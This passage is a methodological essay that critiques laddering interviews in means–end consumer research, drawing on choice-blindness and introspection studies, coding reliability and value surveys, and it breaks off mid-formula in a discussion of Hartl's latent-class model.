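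### The defence of laddering

Thomas Reynolds, who wrote the standard article with Gutman, later defended the method in *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009). He and Phillips compare soft and hard laddering studies that reached different conclusions about the hierarchy. They attribute the differences to violations of the method's assumptions, and explore this explanation by reclassifying the content codes.

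The point about assumptions is only half convincing as a reply to van Rekom and Wierenga. Their questionnaire isn't laddering, because it never asks why, and a ticked box is a poor substitute for a reason in the respondent's own words. But they designed it that way because laddering can't record a link in both directions, so if only data from the upward question counted as evidence, no result could count against the hierarchy.

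The point about codes is a stronger objection to the loops in ordinary ladders. The coders in the weight-loss study agreed on 86% of the answers, which leaves many in doubt. They defined physical appearance as "looking good for oneself" and self-esteem as "feeling good about oneself". A student who wrote that she wanted to feel good about how she looks could have been coded under either, and coding two such answers differently can create a link that runs backwards. Merging the two categories would remove the links between them. The loop between self-esteem, confidence and achievement is harder to remove, because merging self-esteem with confidence would still leave links to and from achievement.

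Miscoding can't explain the mutual links in the questionnaires, because people judged fixed phrases and nobody coded their answers. Another possible explanation is that many of the ideas belong on the same level. Means–end theory doesn't say which of two values should lead to the other, so a mutual link between them wouldn't contradict it. The student data allow a rough check of this explanation. Ten of the eleven ideas appear on the map from the interviews, at four different levels, and 29 of their pairs join ideas at different levels. If the explanation were right, the students should have accepted the upward link in these pairs and mostly rejected the downward one.

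On average, 79% of the students accepted the upward direction and 70% the downward one. The upward direction was more popular in 21 of the 29 pairs, so the interviews had captured some real order among the ideas. But most students also accepted the reverse, and sorting the ideas into levels doesn't remove the links that run both ways.

Interviewers could settle more of this than another questionnaire would. After completing a ladder, they could go back down it and ask whether each link also holds in reverse, which takes five more questions for the snack ladder. The woman would probably reject the idea that eating less makes the chips taste strong, but she might well agree that feeling good about herself makes it easier to stop eating. Interviewers could also start some interviews from the supposed values. If self-esteem is an end, people should have no further answer when asked "Why is that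 important to you?", but in the weight-loss study they often did.

### Centrality instead of height

If people's reasons form a network, an idea's height on the map may depend mostly on where the interviewer started. Van Rekom and Wierenga recommend looking instead at the idea's centrality, which is the total number of links to and from it.

They tested this by having the students rate the importance of each idea on a seven-point scale. Centrality correlated with the average rating at 0.74, while height on the map had almost no correlation with it (−0.09). "Be motivated" was the most central idea, although it was only at the second of four levels. "Get far in your career" was at the third level, and the students rated it the least important. "Feel fine" scored high on every measure.

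Van Rekom and Wierenga's centrality figures contain an error, an average of 10.24 incoming links for "feel fine" when only ten other ideas could lead to it. Recalculating centrality from the printed shares gives a correlation of about 0.7, so the finding still holds. The comparison with height is much weaker because it uses only ten ideas, six of them at the same level, and leaving out "get far in your career" changes the correlation from −0.09 to about 0.2.

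Researchers who have only interview data can count how often people name each idea as an end. In the twenty student interviews, this count correlated with the later importance ratings at 0.60, which is promising but just short of statistical significance. In *Sensemaking from Actions*, van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga base a procedure on the same principle. They use laddering interviews to find the most central means and ends in an organisation, and a survey to examine the links between them.

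A network would also explain why the most central goals in the weight-loss data were in the middle of the map. Self-esteem was part of 30% of all links, while happiness and long life, at the top, were part of 9% each. Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that respondents drift towards the best-connected ideas because so many links lead there, and that asking why again then moves them past these to less connected ideas. The top of the ladder would then reflect the interviewer's persistence more than what the respondent cares about. Another explanation fits the data equally well. An idea that ends a ladder has a link on only one side, so ideas that usually come last will always look less central.

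Centrality also can't replace height for every purpose. A count of links shows how connected an idea is to the others, but not whether it is an end or a very useful means. Money, for example, helps people get almost everything they want, and having most of those things helps in some way to earn more money. It would therefore be central in many people's networks, though few of them want it for its own sake.

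## Checking whether respondents find their reasons or make them up

The reasons in a ladder can be in a sensible order and still be false, because the person may not have acted on any of them. The partygoer in Reynolds and Gutman's wine-cooler interviews had never thought about why he wanted less alcohol among friends, but three questions later he had arrived at "belonging". He may have remembered a reason he already had, but he may also have invented one on the spot, given the kind of answer he sensed the interviewer wanted, or said something more ordinary that the coder turned into a value. Each of these faults needs its own check, because careful coding can't correct an invented reason, and people can still invent reasons when they fill in a form without an interviewer.

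### Reasons that respondents invent

The best-known evidence that people make up their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and explained why. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that people named wasn't real. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

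Invented reasons are hard to spot because they are usually sensible. In another of the studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorising the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box. These reasons may be true, and an interviewer could start a ladder from any of them, but they don't explain why students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" named Tide more often.

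People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, in the other cold and rigid. His accent, looks and mannerisms were much the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these traits had made them dislike the teacher, when they disliked the traits because they disliked him. Similarly, a woman who likes a wine cooler because her friends drink it may come to find its label elegant, and then tell the interviewer that she likes it for the label. The interviewer can't record this reversal in a ladder, because a ladder always runs upwards from the attribute.

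Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than remembering how they decided. Their answer is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. One of the studies supports this directly. Students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without it could only guess at its effect, and they predicted almost the same one, so those who had read the description were probably guessing too.

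Laddering researchers could borrow this method by asking people who have never bought the product to guess the ladder of someone who has, then seeing whether coders can tell the guesses from the buyers' own ladders. If they can't, general knowledge could have supplied the buyers' answers. That wouldn't prove the buyers made up their reasons, because a common belief about why people buy something may be correct. But a link that non-buyers rarely guess, such as buying a strong-tasting chip to eat less, is better evidence that the respondent drew on her own experience.

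Nisbett and Wilson can't say how often people invent reasons outside such experiments, because they deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that some of the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects that the study concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might report accurately that she felt each pair and compared them, without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to defend laddering, because interviewers who ask "Why is that important to you?" are usually trying to find out what moved the respondent.

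A recent set of five studies is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several attributes, such as homes to rent. They used a computer model to work out from the choices how each person had decided, and compared this with the person's own account. Accuracy varied a good deal, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. These findings support respondents' accounts at the bottom of a ladder, where they say which attributes mattered, but are weaker evidence about the links above. Someone may know that she gave more weight to location than to rent, and still be guessing when she explains that location matters for the sake of her family life.

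### Defending a choice they didn't make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket and recruited 180 shoppers. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. After each choice, the shopper sampled the preferred one again and explained why it was better. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenters used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. They quietly turned these jars over before the second sample, so shoppers were explaining why they preferred the one they had rejected.

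Shoppers noticed at once in about 14% of the switched trials. The total rises to about a third if it includes shoppers who said afterwards that they had noticed, or who remarked only that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, fewer than half of the shoppers noticed by any of these criteria. Those who missed the switch were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples hadn't been switched, and they rated the two samples as easy to tell apart. Psychologists call missing such a switch "choice blindness".

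The shoppers may have noticed the switch but been too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues reply that it isn't embarrassing to say a second spoonful tastes different, and that they revealed the trick before asking directly whether the shopper had noticed, when the easy answer was yes. These are good replies, but they don't rule out that some shoppers detected the switch without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues present evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that some detection is covert. The shoppers who said nothing may therefore have noticed more than they seemed to, but they still gave reasons for a preference they had not expressed.

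Hall and colleagues counted who noticed the switch but did not analyse the reasons people gave. Members of the same group had analysed such reasons in a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, described in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013). Explanations of switched choices were about as certain, specific and emotional as explanations of real ones. An interviewer therefore can't take a confident, detailed answer as a sign that the reason is genuine.

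This test could be adapted to laddering without trick jars. The researcher could ask some respondents to answer the why-questions as if they preferred the product they had rejected, then have coders try to pick out those ladders from the rest. If the coders fail, the ladders show only which arguments people can make for a product, and most studies claim to have found more than that.

### Guiding people back to the choice

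Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces to see whether a better interview would help. Thirty students chose one photograph from each of fifteen pairs and explained six of their choices. In three of the six, the experimenter had switched the picture. For two of these, the students received the switched picture and had to say why they had chosen it. For the other, the picture stayed face down while an interviewer spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" but never asked why. The student turned the picture over only after this interview.

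| | Plain "why" | Guided recall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched choices | 48 | 25 |
| Noticed at once | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| Noticed at any point | 16 (33%) | 20 (80%) |
| Average length of the explanation | 208 words | 2,900 words |

(Elsewhere in the article the totals are 46 and 24, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the two conditions differed in more than the question. Students who were asked why were looking at the wrong face as they spoke, while those in the long interview had only their memory of the right one. It would have been fairer to ask "why" with the picture face down too, and to spend as long on it. The interviewer also knew which pictures had been switched. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings for hints about the faces. They argue that an interviewer who wanted students to detect the switch could only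 have tried harder to help them remember, which was the purpose of the interview anyway. But an eager tone as a student reached for the picture could also have helped the student detect the switch.

Remembering a choice is also different from knowing the reason for it. A student who notices the switch has shown that he remembers the face, but he could still be as wrong about why he preferred it as the shoppers were about the stockings.

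When a respondent is stuck, Reynolds and Gutman's interviewer asks about a real occasion. A small, easy improvement would be to begin every ladder that way, by having the respondent recount a recent purchase before the first "why".

### When a new reason is good enough

Defenders of laddering can reply that a reason may be the respondent's own even if they first thought of it during the interview. People often work out what they think when somebody asks them. If the answer fits the other things they care about, and they stand by it later, calling it "made up" seems unfair.

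Whether this reply works depends on what the ladder is for. If the partygoer is deciding what to bring to his next party, what matters is whether he wants to belong and whether drinking coolers instead of cocktails will help, even if belonging wasn't on his mind last weekend. The same goes for a student who realises during an interview about employers that she would rather learn something than earn more. For planning and reflection, a new reason can be as good as an old one, and helping somebody find it may be the most useful thing the interviewer does.

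The reply fails if a researcher wants to explain a past choice, because a reason that someone forms in an interview on Tuesday can't have made him buy a drink the Saturday before. This objection applies to most maps of values, since readers take them to show why customers buy the product, even if the report only describes how customers "see" it.

For planning, too, somebody has to check that respondents stand by their reasons. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues recommend "respondent validation", which means showing respondents the results and asking for their opinion. This should catch bad misreadings, but people readily accept a plausible account of themselves, just as most of the jam tasters accepted a jam they had turned down. A stricter check would be to return after a few weeks, show the respondent several ladders that start from the same attribute, only one of which is hers, and ask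 which she would stand by. If she picks other people's ladders as readily as her own, her agreement with her own means little.

The interview may also change what the respondent wants. Hall and colleagues mention an experiment, unpublished at the time, in which secretly reversing people's choices substantially altered their preferences when they chose again. If explaining a preference helps create it, a respondent may endorse "belonging" weeks later only because an interviewer led her to say it.

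### What the interviewer wants to hear

Reynolds and Gutman want the interviewer to come across as a "very interested yet neutral recorder". They also want the interviewer to control the conversation by being as direct as possible and leaving the respondent few ways to respond, in a format that only "appears to be" unstructured. Repeatedly asking why is supposed to help with this, because it makes the interviewer seem genuinely interested and so commands respect. The aim is to get below the respondent's "surface reasons and rationalizations".

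It is hard to do all this and remain neutral, because even an interviewer who shows no reaction lets the respondent know, by asking again, that the last answer wasn't enough. The partygoer and the woman who drinks coolers in bars both say they have never really thought about why. The interviewer asks him three more questions and her five, and both ladders end in belonging. The interviewer doesn't suggest belonging or any other value in either dialogue, but makes it clear by continuing to ask that the respondents have to come up with something.

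Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report in *Discussing Laddering Application* that Klaus and Suzanne Grunert took a similar view. The Grunerts thought interviewers leave people free to use their own ideas, but respondents who know little about a product may form new associations when pressed to move up the ladder, just to meet the demands of the task. This demand effect is also a form of invention, but a less insistent interviewer could have prevented it, which was not true with the stockings.

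Different interviewers getting different values would be one sign of a demand effect. If respondents are assigned to interviewers at random, and one interviewer hears about belonging twice as often as her colleague, the interviewers are probably part of the reason. The researcher only needs to record who conducted each interview. But this check can miss real differences in small samples. With 25 respondents per interviewer, a true difference between 20% and 40% would probably not reach statistical significance.

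Researchers can also mark every answer in the transcripts that came after the respondent had said "I don't know" or "no particular reason", and draw the map with and without these answers. If most of the values disappear when these answers are left out, the researchers should tell readers that the values depend on the probing. The wine-cooler dialogues would do badly on this check, but Reynolds and Gutman chose them to illustrate the probes.

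A more conclusive experiment would have the interviewer accept "no particular reason" the first time from a randomly chosen half of the respondents and probe the others as usual. The comparison of interviews with paper forms among Brazilian students doesn't isolate the effect of probing, because the two formats differed in other ways too. Petitmengin and colleagues changed the wording of the questions, the length of the interview and what the student was looking at. Neither study varied only the interviewer or only the number of why-questions, so neither shows how large the demand effect in a laddering interview is.

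### What the coder reads in

The man who mows the lawn spoke of a reward for finishing a chore he dislikes. Reynolds and Gutman coded this as "accomplishment", but he may just have been glad it was over. They coded the woman in the bar under "belonging", though another coder might have seen ambition in her wish for a sophisticated image.

Readers can't see this fault in finished data unless the researcher prints some of the original answers. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues suggest that researchers have others audit their coding and be honest about their own values and expectations. But auditors with the same training may share the same habits. Means–end theory leads coders to expect a value at the top of a ladder, so a better test is to shuffle the answers and have somebody code each one without seeing its place in the ladder. If "completing a chore" is coded as "accomplishment" only when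 the coder knows it came last, the coder got the value from the theory and not from the answer.

### What agreement and repetition can show

Reynolds and Gutman call reliability checks across several coders the key to consistent coding. In the weight-loss study by Pieters and colleagues, the coders agreed on 86% of the answers. A map consists of links between answers, and two coders record the same link only if they agree on the answers at both ends. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on about 74% of the links and about 64% of full ladders of three answers.

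Some agreement also comes about by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each coder handed out the codes at random, in the proportions that he or she actually used. With twelve equally common codes, $p_e$ is only about 8%, so an agreement of 86% gives a kappa of 0.85. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ladder reaches a value, the correction matters much more. If both coders say yes 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of the ladders by luck, and the same 86% gives a kappa of only 0.56.

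Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the ladders are true. Suppose all 52 stocking shoppers had said that their pair was better made. Two coders would have filed every answer under "quality" and agreed perfectly, even though the stockings were identical. Coders can only agree about what respondents said, so high agreement rules out only one kind of error in a map, though low agreement is still a reason to distrust it.

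Laddering the same people again a few weeks later, with a different interviewer, tests more of the procedure. If the second set of ladders is quite different, the first was a poor guide to anything stable, although some of the change may be harmless, because a person with two good reasons can mention a different one each time. Similar ladders are harder to interpret. The respondent may remember what she said last time, or she may work out the same plausible reason from scratch, as the readers of the novel presumably would have if asked twice. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues cite a 1999 article in which Botschen, Thelen and Pieters warned that little was known about the reliability or validity of hard laddering, even though a form is much easier to repeat than an interview.

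Comparing separate samples avoids the problem of memory. The Brazilian study did this in effect, and its two groups shared only three of their five values, though the difference in format probably explains some of the mismatch.

A researcher with a single sample can split it in half at random and draw a map from each half. If the groups are small, the two maps may disagree about many links by chance, as with the two imagined teams interviewing Ugandan farmers. Repeating the random split many times shows how much two halves normally differ. The researcher can then split the sample by interviewer. If those two maps differ more than nearly all the random pairs do, and the interviewers had similar respondents, the difference probably comes from the interviewers.

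## Explaining why ladders end at the same few values

Ladders about very different subjects often end at the same stock values, which are general, approved ends such as self-esteem or accomplishment. If a ladder about chips and a ladder about aircraft both end in self-esteem, a researcher learns little about either product from that value.

### How often the same values recur

The table lists the ends from laddering research on seven subjects. Van Rekom and Wierenga reprint the airline ladder from a 1984 paper by Reynolds and Gutman. The tennis values come from a 1994 study by Mulvey and colleagues, which McDonald, Thyne and McMorland discuss in their 2008 research note, *Means-End Theory in Tourism Research*. Earlier sections described the other studies.

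| Subject | Evidence | Ends include |
|---|---|---|
| Snack chips | One ladder | Self-esteem |
| Airlines | One ladder | Accomplishment, then self-esteem |
| Wine coolers | Map from 67 hypothetical ladders | Accomplishment, family, belonging, self-esteem |
| Losing weight | Map from 51 students | Happiness, long life |
| Universities | Interviews and forms from 36 students | Accomplishment, social recognition, being capable, pleasure, family security, self-respect, equality |
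| Employers | Interviews with 20 students | Feeling fine |
| Tennis rackets | Map of players' reasons | Playing my best, fun and enjoyment |

Self-esteem or self-respect is an end for four of the seven subjects. A word for feeling good, such as happiness, pleasure or enjoyment, appears for four. Accomplishment is at or next to the top for three, and family appears for two. Belonging appears only for wine coolers, and security only as "family security".

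Self-esteem appears among these values mostly because of one pair of researchers, Reynolds and Gutman, whose examples include the chips, the aircraft and the wine coolers. Without those three examples, self-esteem is an end only on the Brazilian forms, as "self-respect", while all four subjects whose ladders end at feeling good remain. Seven examples are too few to show how common each value is, but they suggest that self-esteem's prominence has as much to do with a research tradition as with consumers.

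At least five things could make the same values recur, and each predicts something different:

- People may really share a small number of ends. They should then name these in their own words, even when neither interviewer nor coder has a list, and should be willing to give up other things for them.
- Coders may sort varied answers into a standard list. A different list should then produce different ends.
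- Abstract words may be few and flexible. People who use the same word should then disagree about what counts as an example.
- Interviewers may stop at the first answer that sounds like a value. One more "why" should then produce another answer.
- Respondents may offer truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone accepts and hardly anyone has had to defend. They should then have few reasons for the value, and should rate it differently after looking for some.

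Several of these may be true at once, even of a single ladder.

### Values that come from a list

McDonald and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what counts as the end of a ladder. In hard laddering, which for them includes strictly structured interviews, a ladder ends when the respondent has no further answer, so the end is her last answer, in her own words. The tennis study therefore counted "play my best" as a value, although McDonald and colleagues consider it a personal goal rather than a terminal value.

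In soft laddering, the respondent sometimes never states the value at the end of the ladder. The researcher infers it from the transcript, using a published list of values by Rokeach, Lynn Kahle or Shalom Schwartz. An interview that never reaches a value on the list may produce no ladder. In one study of visitors to heritage attractions in Scotland, 41 interviews produced only 30 ladders, so at least 11 visitors contributed none. McDonald and colleagues ask whether such visitors were expressing values that the lists lack, and advise researchers to check the transcripts for them. Rokeach called his selection of 18 terminal and 18 instrumental values "intuitive", and didn't expect anyone working independently to arrive at the same ones.

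In practice the two conventions overlap. Kilwinger and van Dam used soft laddering but had their interviewers ask why until the farmer reached a "dead end". Hard laddering studies often borrow wording from the lists. "Fun and enjoyment" in the tennis study echoes Kahle's list, as does "warm relationships" in another study. Studies that use different lists can also agree just because the lists overlap, since Kahle and Schwartz both took some of their values from Rokeach.

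The values in the Brazilian comparison also seem to be taken from Rokeach's lists. All seven appear there almost word for word, and the students probably didn't phrase them that way. (One of them, "capable", is an instrumental value, so it isn't an end by Rokeach's own definition.) But the lists can't fully explain why the interviews and the forms shared three of their five values, since two random sets of five from Rokeach's 36 would share fewer than one on average. This comparison is rough, because some of the 36, such as salvation, were unlikely to come up when students talked about choosing a university.

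McDonald and colleagues see advantages in a list because it keeps out ladders that stop short of a value and lets researchers compare tourists at different destinations. But some of the similarity researchers find will come from the list.

To measure how much the list affects the results, two teams could code the same transcripts. One would use Rokeach's list, and the other would group the respondents' last answers by similarity and name the groups only afterwards. If self-esteem is common in the first team's results and rare in the second's, it came from the list. The second team would still have to decide how broad its groups should be, and Kilwinger and van Dam call the guidelines on this "notoriously vague". Reynolds and Gutman want codes broad enough to apply to more than one respondent, but not so broad that they lose "too much" meaning. Requiring each code to cover more than one respondent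 favours stock values even without a list, because coders have to merge or drop any end that only one person has.

### Stopping at the first value

Accomplishment is the last entry on the ladder of the man who drinks a wine cooler after mowing the lawn. On the airline ladder it is the last but one:

aircraft type → more space → physical comfort → get more done → accomplishment → self-esteem

Accomplishment may be an end for the man and a means for the air passenger, but the man's ladder can't show this because nobody asked him why accomplishment mattered. Self-esteem may not be the final value either, since it was often a means in the weight-loss study.

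An experiment could test whether ladders end at the same few values because interviewers stop asking too early. Interviewers would stop at the first recognisable value with a randomly chosen half of the respondents, and keep asking the other half why until those respondents had no answer. If the second group's ladders mostly continue past self-esteem and accomplishment to something else, these values are common at the top because interviewers stop there.

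### Values as truisms

Asking why until the respondent has no answer creates another problem, because people also run out of reasons for things they have never had to defend. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs such as "It is good to brush your teeth every day." People agreed strongly but often couldn't say why, and a paragraph or two of counterarguments could change their minds.

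*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) tested whether people agree with values but have few arguments to support them. Agreement is easy to show with a rating scale. To test for supporting arguments, Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values. They reasoned that people who already had good reasons would have no cause to change their ratings, while people who found that they had few might.

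The ratings did change in the first experiment. In the second, they changed only when the researchers hadn't supplied supporting reasons, which shows that thinking about a value isn't enough to change its rating. The same effect appeared in the third experiment across people who differed on a range of traits. Ratings given after the analysis also predicted people's related attitudes less well, but only among "high self-monitors", people who adjust how they come across to suit the people around them.

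In the Opinion Science podcast interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio calls values "the backstops for arguments" and says that people can rarely go further. Much the same happens at the top of a ladder. But means–end theory also predicts that people will fall silent when they reach an end, so silence can't show whether a respondent has reached an end or a truism.

The change in ratings is better evidence, because someone who wants a thing for its own sake shouldn't want it more or less when she can't find a reason for it. The change also raises a problem for laddering. An interviewer who asks "Why is that important to you?" about a value is doing roughly what Maio and Olson did, and may change the value while trying to record it.

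People can care about a value without having arguments for it. On Maio and Olson's account, as summarised in *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006), values get their importance from strong feelings and memories of having acted on them, not from arguments. Later experiments suggest that arguments still make a difference. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that people who had first built up a case for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) found that thinking of reasons for a value led people to act on it more than just being reminded of it did. A respondent who names belonging but has never thought about why it matters may therefore hold it less firmly than its place at the top of her ladder suggests.

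These later experiments concerned equality and helpfulness, which people are expected to endorse in public. Self-esteem and pleasure may behave differently, so researchers would have to repeat the test with the values that actually end ladders. A laddering study could easily include this test. Respondents would rate a set of values before and after the interview, and the researcher would check whether ratings of the values at the top of their ladders had changed more than ratings of the others.

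### The case for shared ends

Ladders may also end at the same few values because people really do share them. Schwartz argued that values represent three needs that all people have: the biological needs of the individual, the need to get along with others, and the survival of the group. He and his colleagues asked people in more than 60 countries to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. In most countries, the same values tended to go together and the same ones tended to conflict. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the values in this theory as having a "near-universal meaning", although people differ substantially in how important they consider each one.

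If people everywhere recognise the same values, that would help explain why ladders about chips and aircraft end at the same ones. But Schwartz's respondents rated values they were given, which shows that they understood and approved of them, not that they would have named them unprompted. Schwartz also sorted the values into ten types, and some of these, such as tradition, conformity and concern for the welfare of all, are almost absent from the seven subjects above. Perhaps those values don't influence a purchase like a tennis racket. But then shared values can't be the whole explanation, because something about the subject or the interview must select a few of the ten.

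Schwartz's work also undermines the idea of a top level. According to Frost, Schwartz found no evidence for Rokeach's distinction between terminal and instrumental values. If people differ mostly in how they prioritize values, a ladder is a poor way to find those differences, because it doesn't record how much each value matters.

Aristotle makes an older argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every chain ends in happiness. He claims that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for themselves and partly for the sake of happiness, but never choose happiness for the sake of anything else. He also argues that reasons have to end somewhere, or wanting would be pointless. But even if every chain has an end, it doesn't follow that they all have the same one.

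The weight-loss data partly support Aristotle, because happiness, unlike self-esteem, was nearly always an end. If asked, many people would probably also say that self-esteem matters because it makes them happier.

John Stuart Mill strengthened the claim in *Utilitarianism* by counting anything people want for its own sake, such as music or virtue, as part of their happiness. This makes it almost impossible to find a counterexample, because any other end a respondent names also counts as part of happiness. A researcher who followed Mill would draw a map with a single value at the top. The map might well be correct, but only the levels below that value would help tell one customer from another.

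### One word, different ends

Self-esteem can hide differences in the same way. The woman who eats flavoured chips reaches self-esteem through a better figure, and the air passenger reaches it through getting more work done. "Self-esteem" might be one word for two ends, being pleased with one's looks and being proud of one's work. A defender of means–end theory would say that the two people want the same thing and have found different means to it, which is what a map is supposed to show.

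Rokeach thought that American conservatives probably used "freedom" to mean a lack of restraint on individual initiative, while socialists used it to mean enough restraint to ensure greater equality. People also understand less political values differently. When Maio and his colleagues asked for examples of protecting the environment, Brazilians mentioned saving water but not recycling, while in Britain recycling came first and nobody mentioned water. The example a person has in mind can also affect behaviour. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) found that people acted in a more egalitarian way after thinking about a typical example of equality than after an atypical one. A coder who records only the word "equality" misses which kind of example the person had in mind.

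The same flexibility lets people use values to defend a choice they have already made. Frost describes a 1988 study by Kristiansen and Zanna in which people on opposite sides of the abortion debate differed in which values they considered relevant to it, beyond any difference in how much they cared about those values. They may have taken a side first and then looked for values to support it. Shoppers can likewise choose a drink first and then look for values to justify the choice.

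Kelly's constructs have two sides, so an interviewer can quickly check what people mean by self-esteem by asking each of them for its opposite. If the woman says "feeling fat" and the passenger says "feeling lazy", the coder has good reason not to put their answers under one heading.

Asking what each would give up is more demanding. If the woman wants self-esteem from any source, another source should do as well. The interviewer could ask her to imagine a promotion that raised her self-esteem as much as a better figure would, and then ask whether she would still avoid ordinary chips. If she says yes, she wants the figure for some reason other than self-esteem in general. A real choice would be better evidence than her answer about an imaginary promotion.

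The interviewer can also ladder downwards from the value, by asking "What gives you self-esteem?" and then what leads to each answer. This lets the respondent take a completely different route, whereas checking whether a link on the finished ladder holds in reverse does not. The woman might name her job, her children and her friends, and never get to her figure, let alone to chips. Her original ladder could still be true, since chips may make a small contribution that doesn't come to mind. But an advertiser would learn that self-esteem has much less to do with chips than the upward ladder suggests.

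The downward ladder would be more informative if the interviewer gave the woman three values, only one of which she had named herself, and asked her to connect each with flavoured chips. She might connect belonging to chips through parties, and security through good health. If she makes these connections as easily as the one from self-esteem, the value she named, then any stock value would have fitted at the top of her ladder.

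## Comparing ladders with value surveys and with choices

Psychologists use surveys to measure how important values are to people, and economists and marketers use choice tasks to measure how much features affect what people buy. A ladder records neither, so one person can give accurate answers in all three and still seem to contradict herself.

### Ranking values and trading features

In Rokeach's survey, people rank his 18 terminal values, and then his 18 instrumental ones, by their importance as guiding principles in life. Someone who cares equally about freedom and family security has to put one of them lower, and the ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters to them than the next. Kahle's List of Values has only nine entries, which people usually rate. Schwartz's first questionnaire also uses ratings, from −1 for a value the person opposes to 7 for one of supreme importance.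 In a later version, people read short descriptions of a person's aims and say how much that person is like them. Ratings allow ties, but a respondent can also rate almost everything as very important.

Like laddering, all these surveys rely on self-report. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that researchers still ask whether values influence behaviour at all.

In a choice task, nobody has to say what matters to them. In conjoint analysis, people typically rate or rank whole products that differ in several features at once. In a discrete choice experiment, they pick one option from each of several sets. The researcher then looks for the weights that best explain the answers. The most common model for choices gives each option $i$ a utility $V_i$, the sum of the weights of its features, and turns utilities into probabilities:

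$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

If a person keeps paying extra for a feature, she must give it a lot of weight relative to money. Her choices show how much she will give up for the feature, but not why she wants it.

### An imagined yoghurt buyer

Suppose that Anna, an imaginary respondent, completes all three tasks. In Schwartz's survey she gives protecting the environment a 7 and accomplishment a 4. Her ladder about yoghurt is:

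thick texture → keeps me full → no snacks at work → get more done → accomplishment

In the choice task, a thick texture has a weight of 1.2 and each extra euro has a weight of −4, so thickness is worth 30 cents to her. Thick yoghurt costs 50 cents more than thin at her supermarket. The formula gives her a 31% chance of choosing thick over thin, so she mostly buys thin.

All three results can be right. The environment isn't on her ladder because every yoghurt on the shelf comes in the same kind of plastic pot, and as far as she knows they all do about the same harm. If the shop started selling one in a returnable jar, she might choose it that day for the sake of the environment, without any change in her values. Accomplishment is at the top of the ladder because it is the value that thick yoghurt helps her achieve, even though she cares more about other things. Thickness is a real reason for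 her preference, but the price usually outweighs it. If the thick yoghurt cost only 10 cents more, she would choose it 69% of the time.

A researcher who had only Anna's ladder might report that she buys yoghurt for a sense of accomplishment, even though most of the pots in her fridge are the thin kind.

### Evidence from the same people

It is hard to find studies that give the same people both a laddering interview and a value survey and report how well the results agree. There is therefore little support for assuming that the value at the top of someone's ladder is one of their most important values.

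Even a fairly large overlap wouldn't settle this. Suppose each person's ladders end in two of Rokeach's terminal values, and the researcher checks whether either is among that person's top five. Chance alone would produce at least one match for 49% of people. The rate would be higher if ladders tend to end in values that nearly everyone ranks highly. A fairer test would compare each person's ladders with her own survey and with other people's. If her own survey doesn't fit better than a stranger's, the ladders provide no information about her particular priorities.

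Research on choices is a little further along. In *Consumer Perception and Decision Behaviour*, Hartl (2006) found no systematic method for analysing how means–end data affect what consumers do. He cites one exception, a 1994 study in which Bagozzi and Dabholkar used regression to test whether people who made certain links also behaved differently. Grunert and Bech-Larsen (2005) had already studied a closely related question in *Explaining choice option attractiveness by beliefs elicited by the laddering method*.

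Hartl proposes a model that assumes hidden groups of consumers and uses both their choices and their ladders to find the groups. Leaving out personal characteristics, it has the form

$$P(i, y) = \sum_s P(i \mid s)\,F(y \mid s)\,W(s)$$

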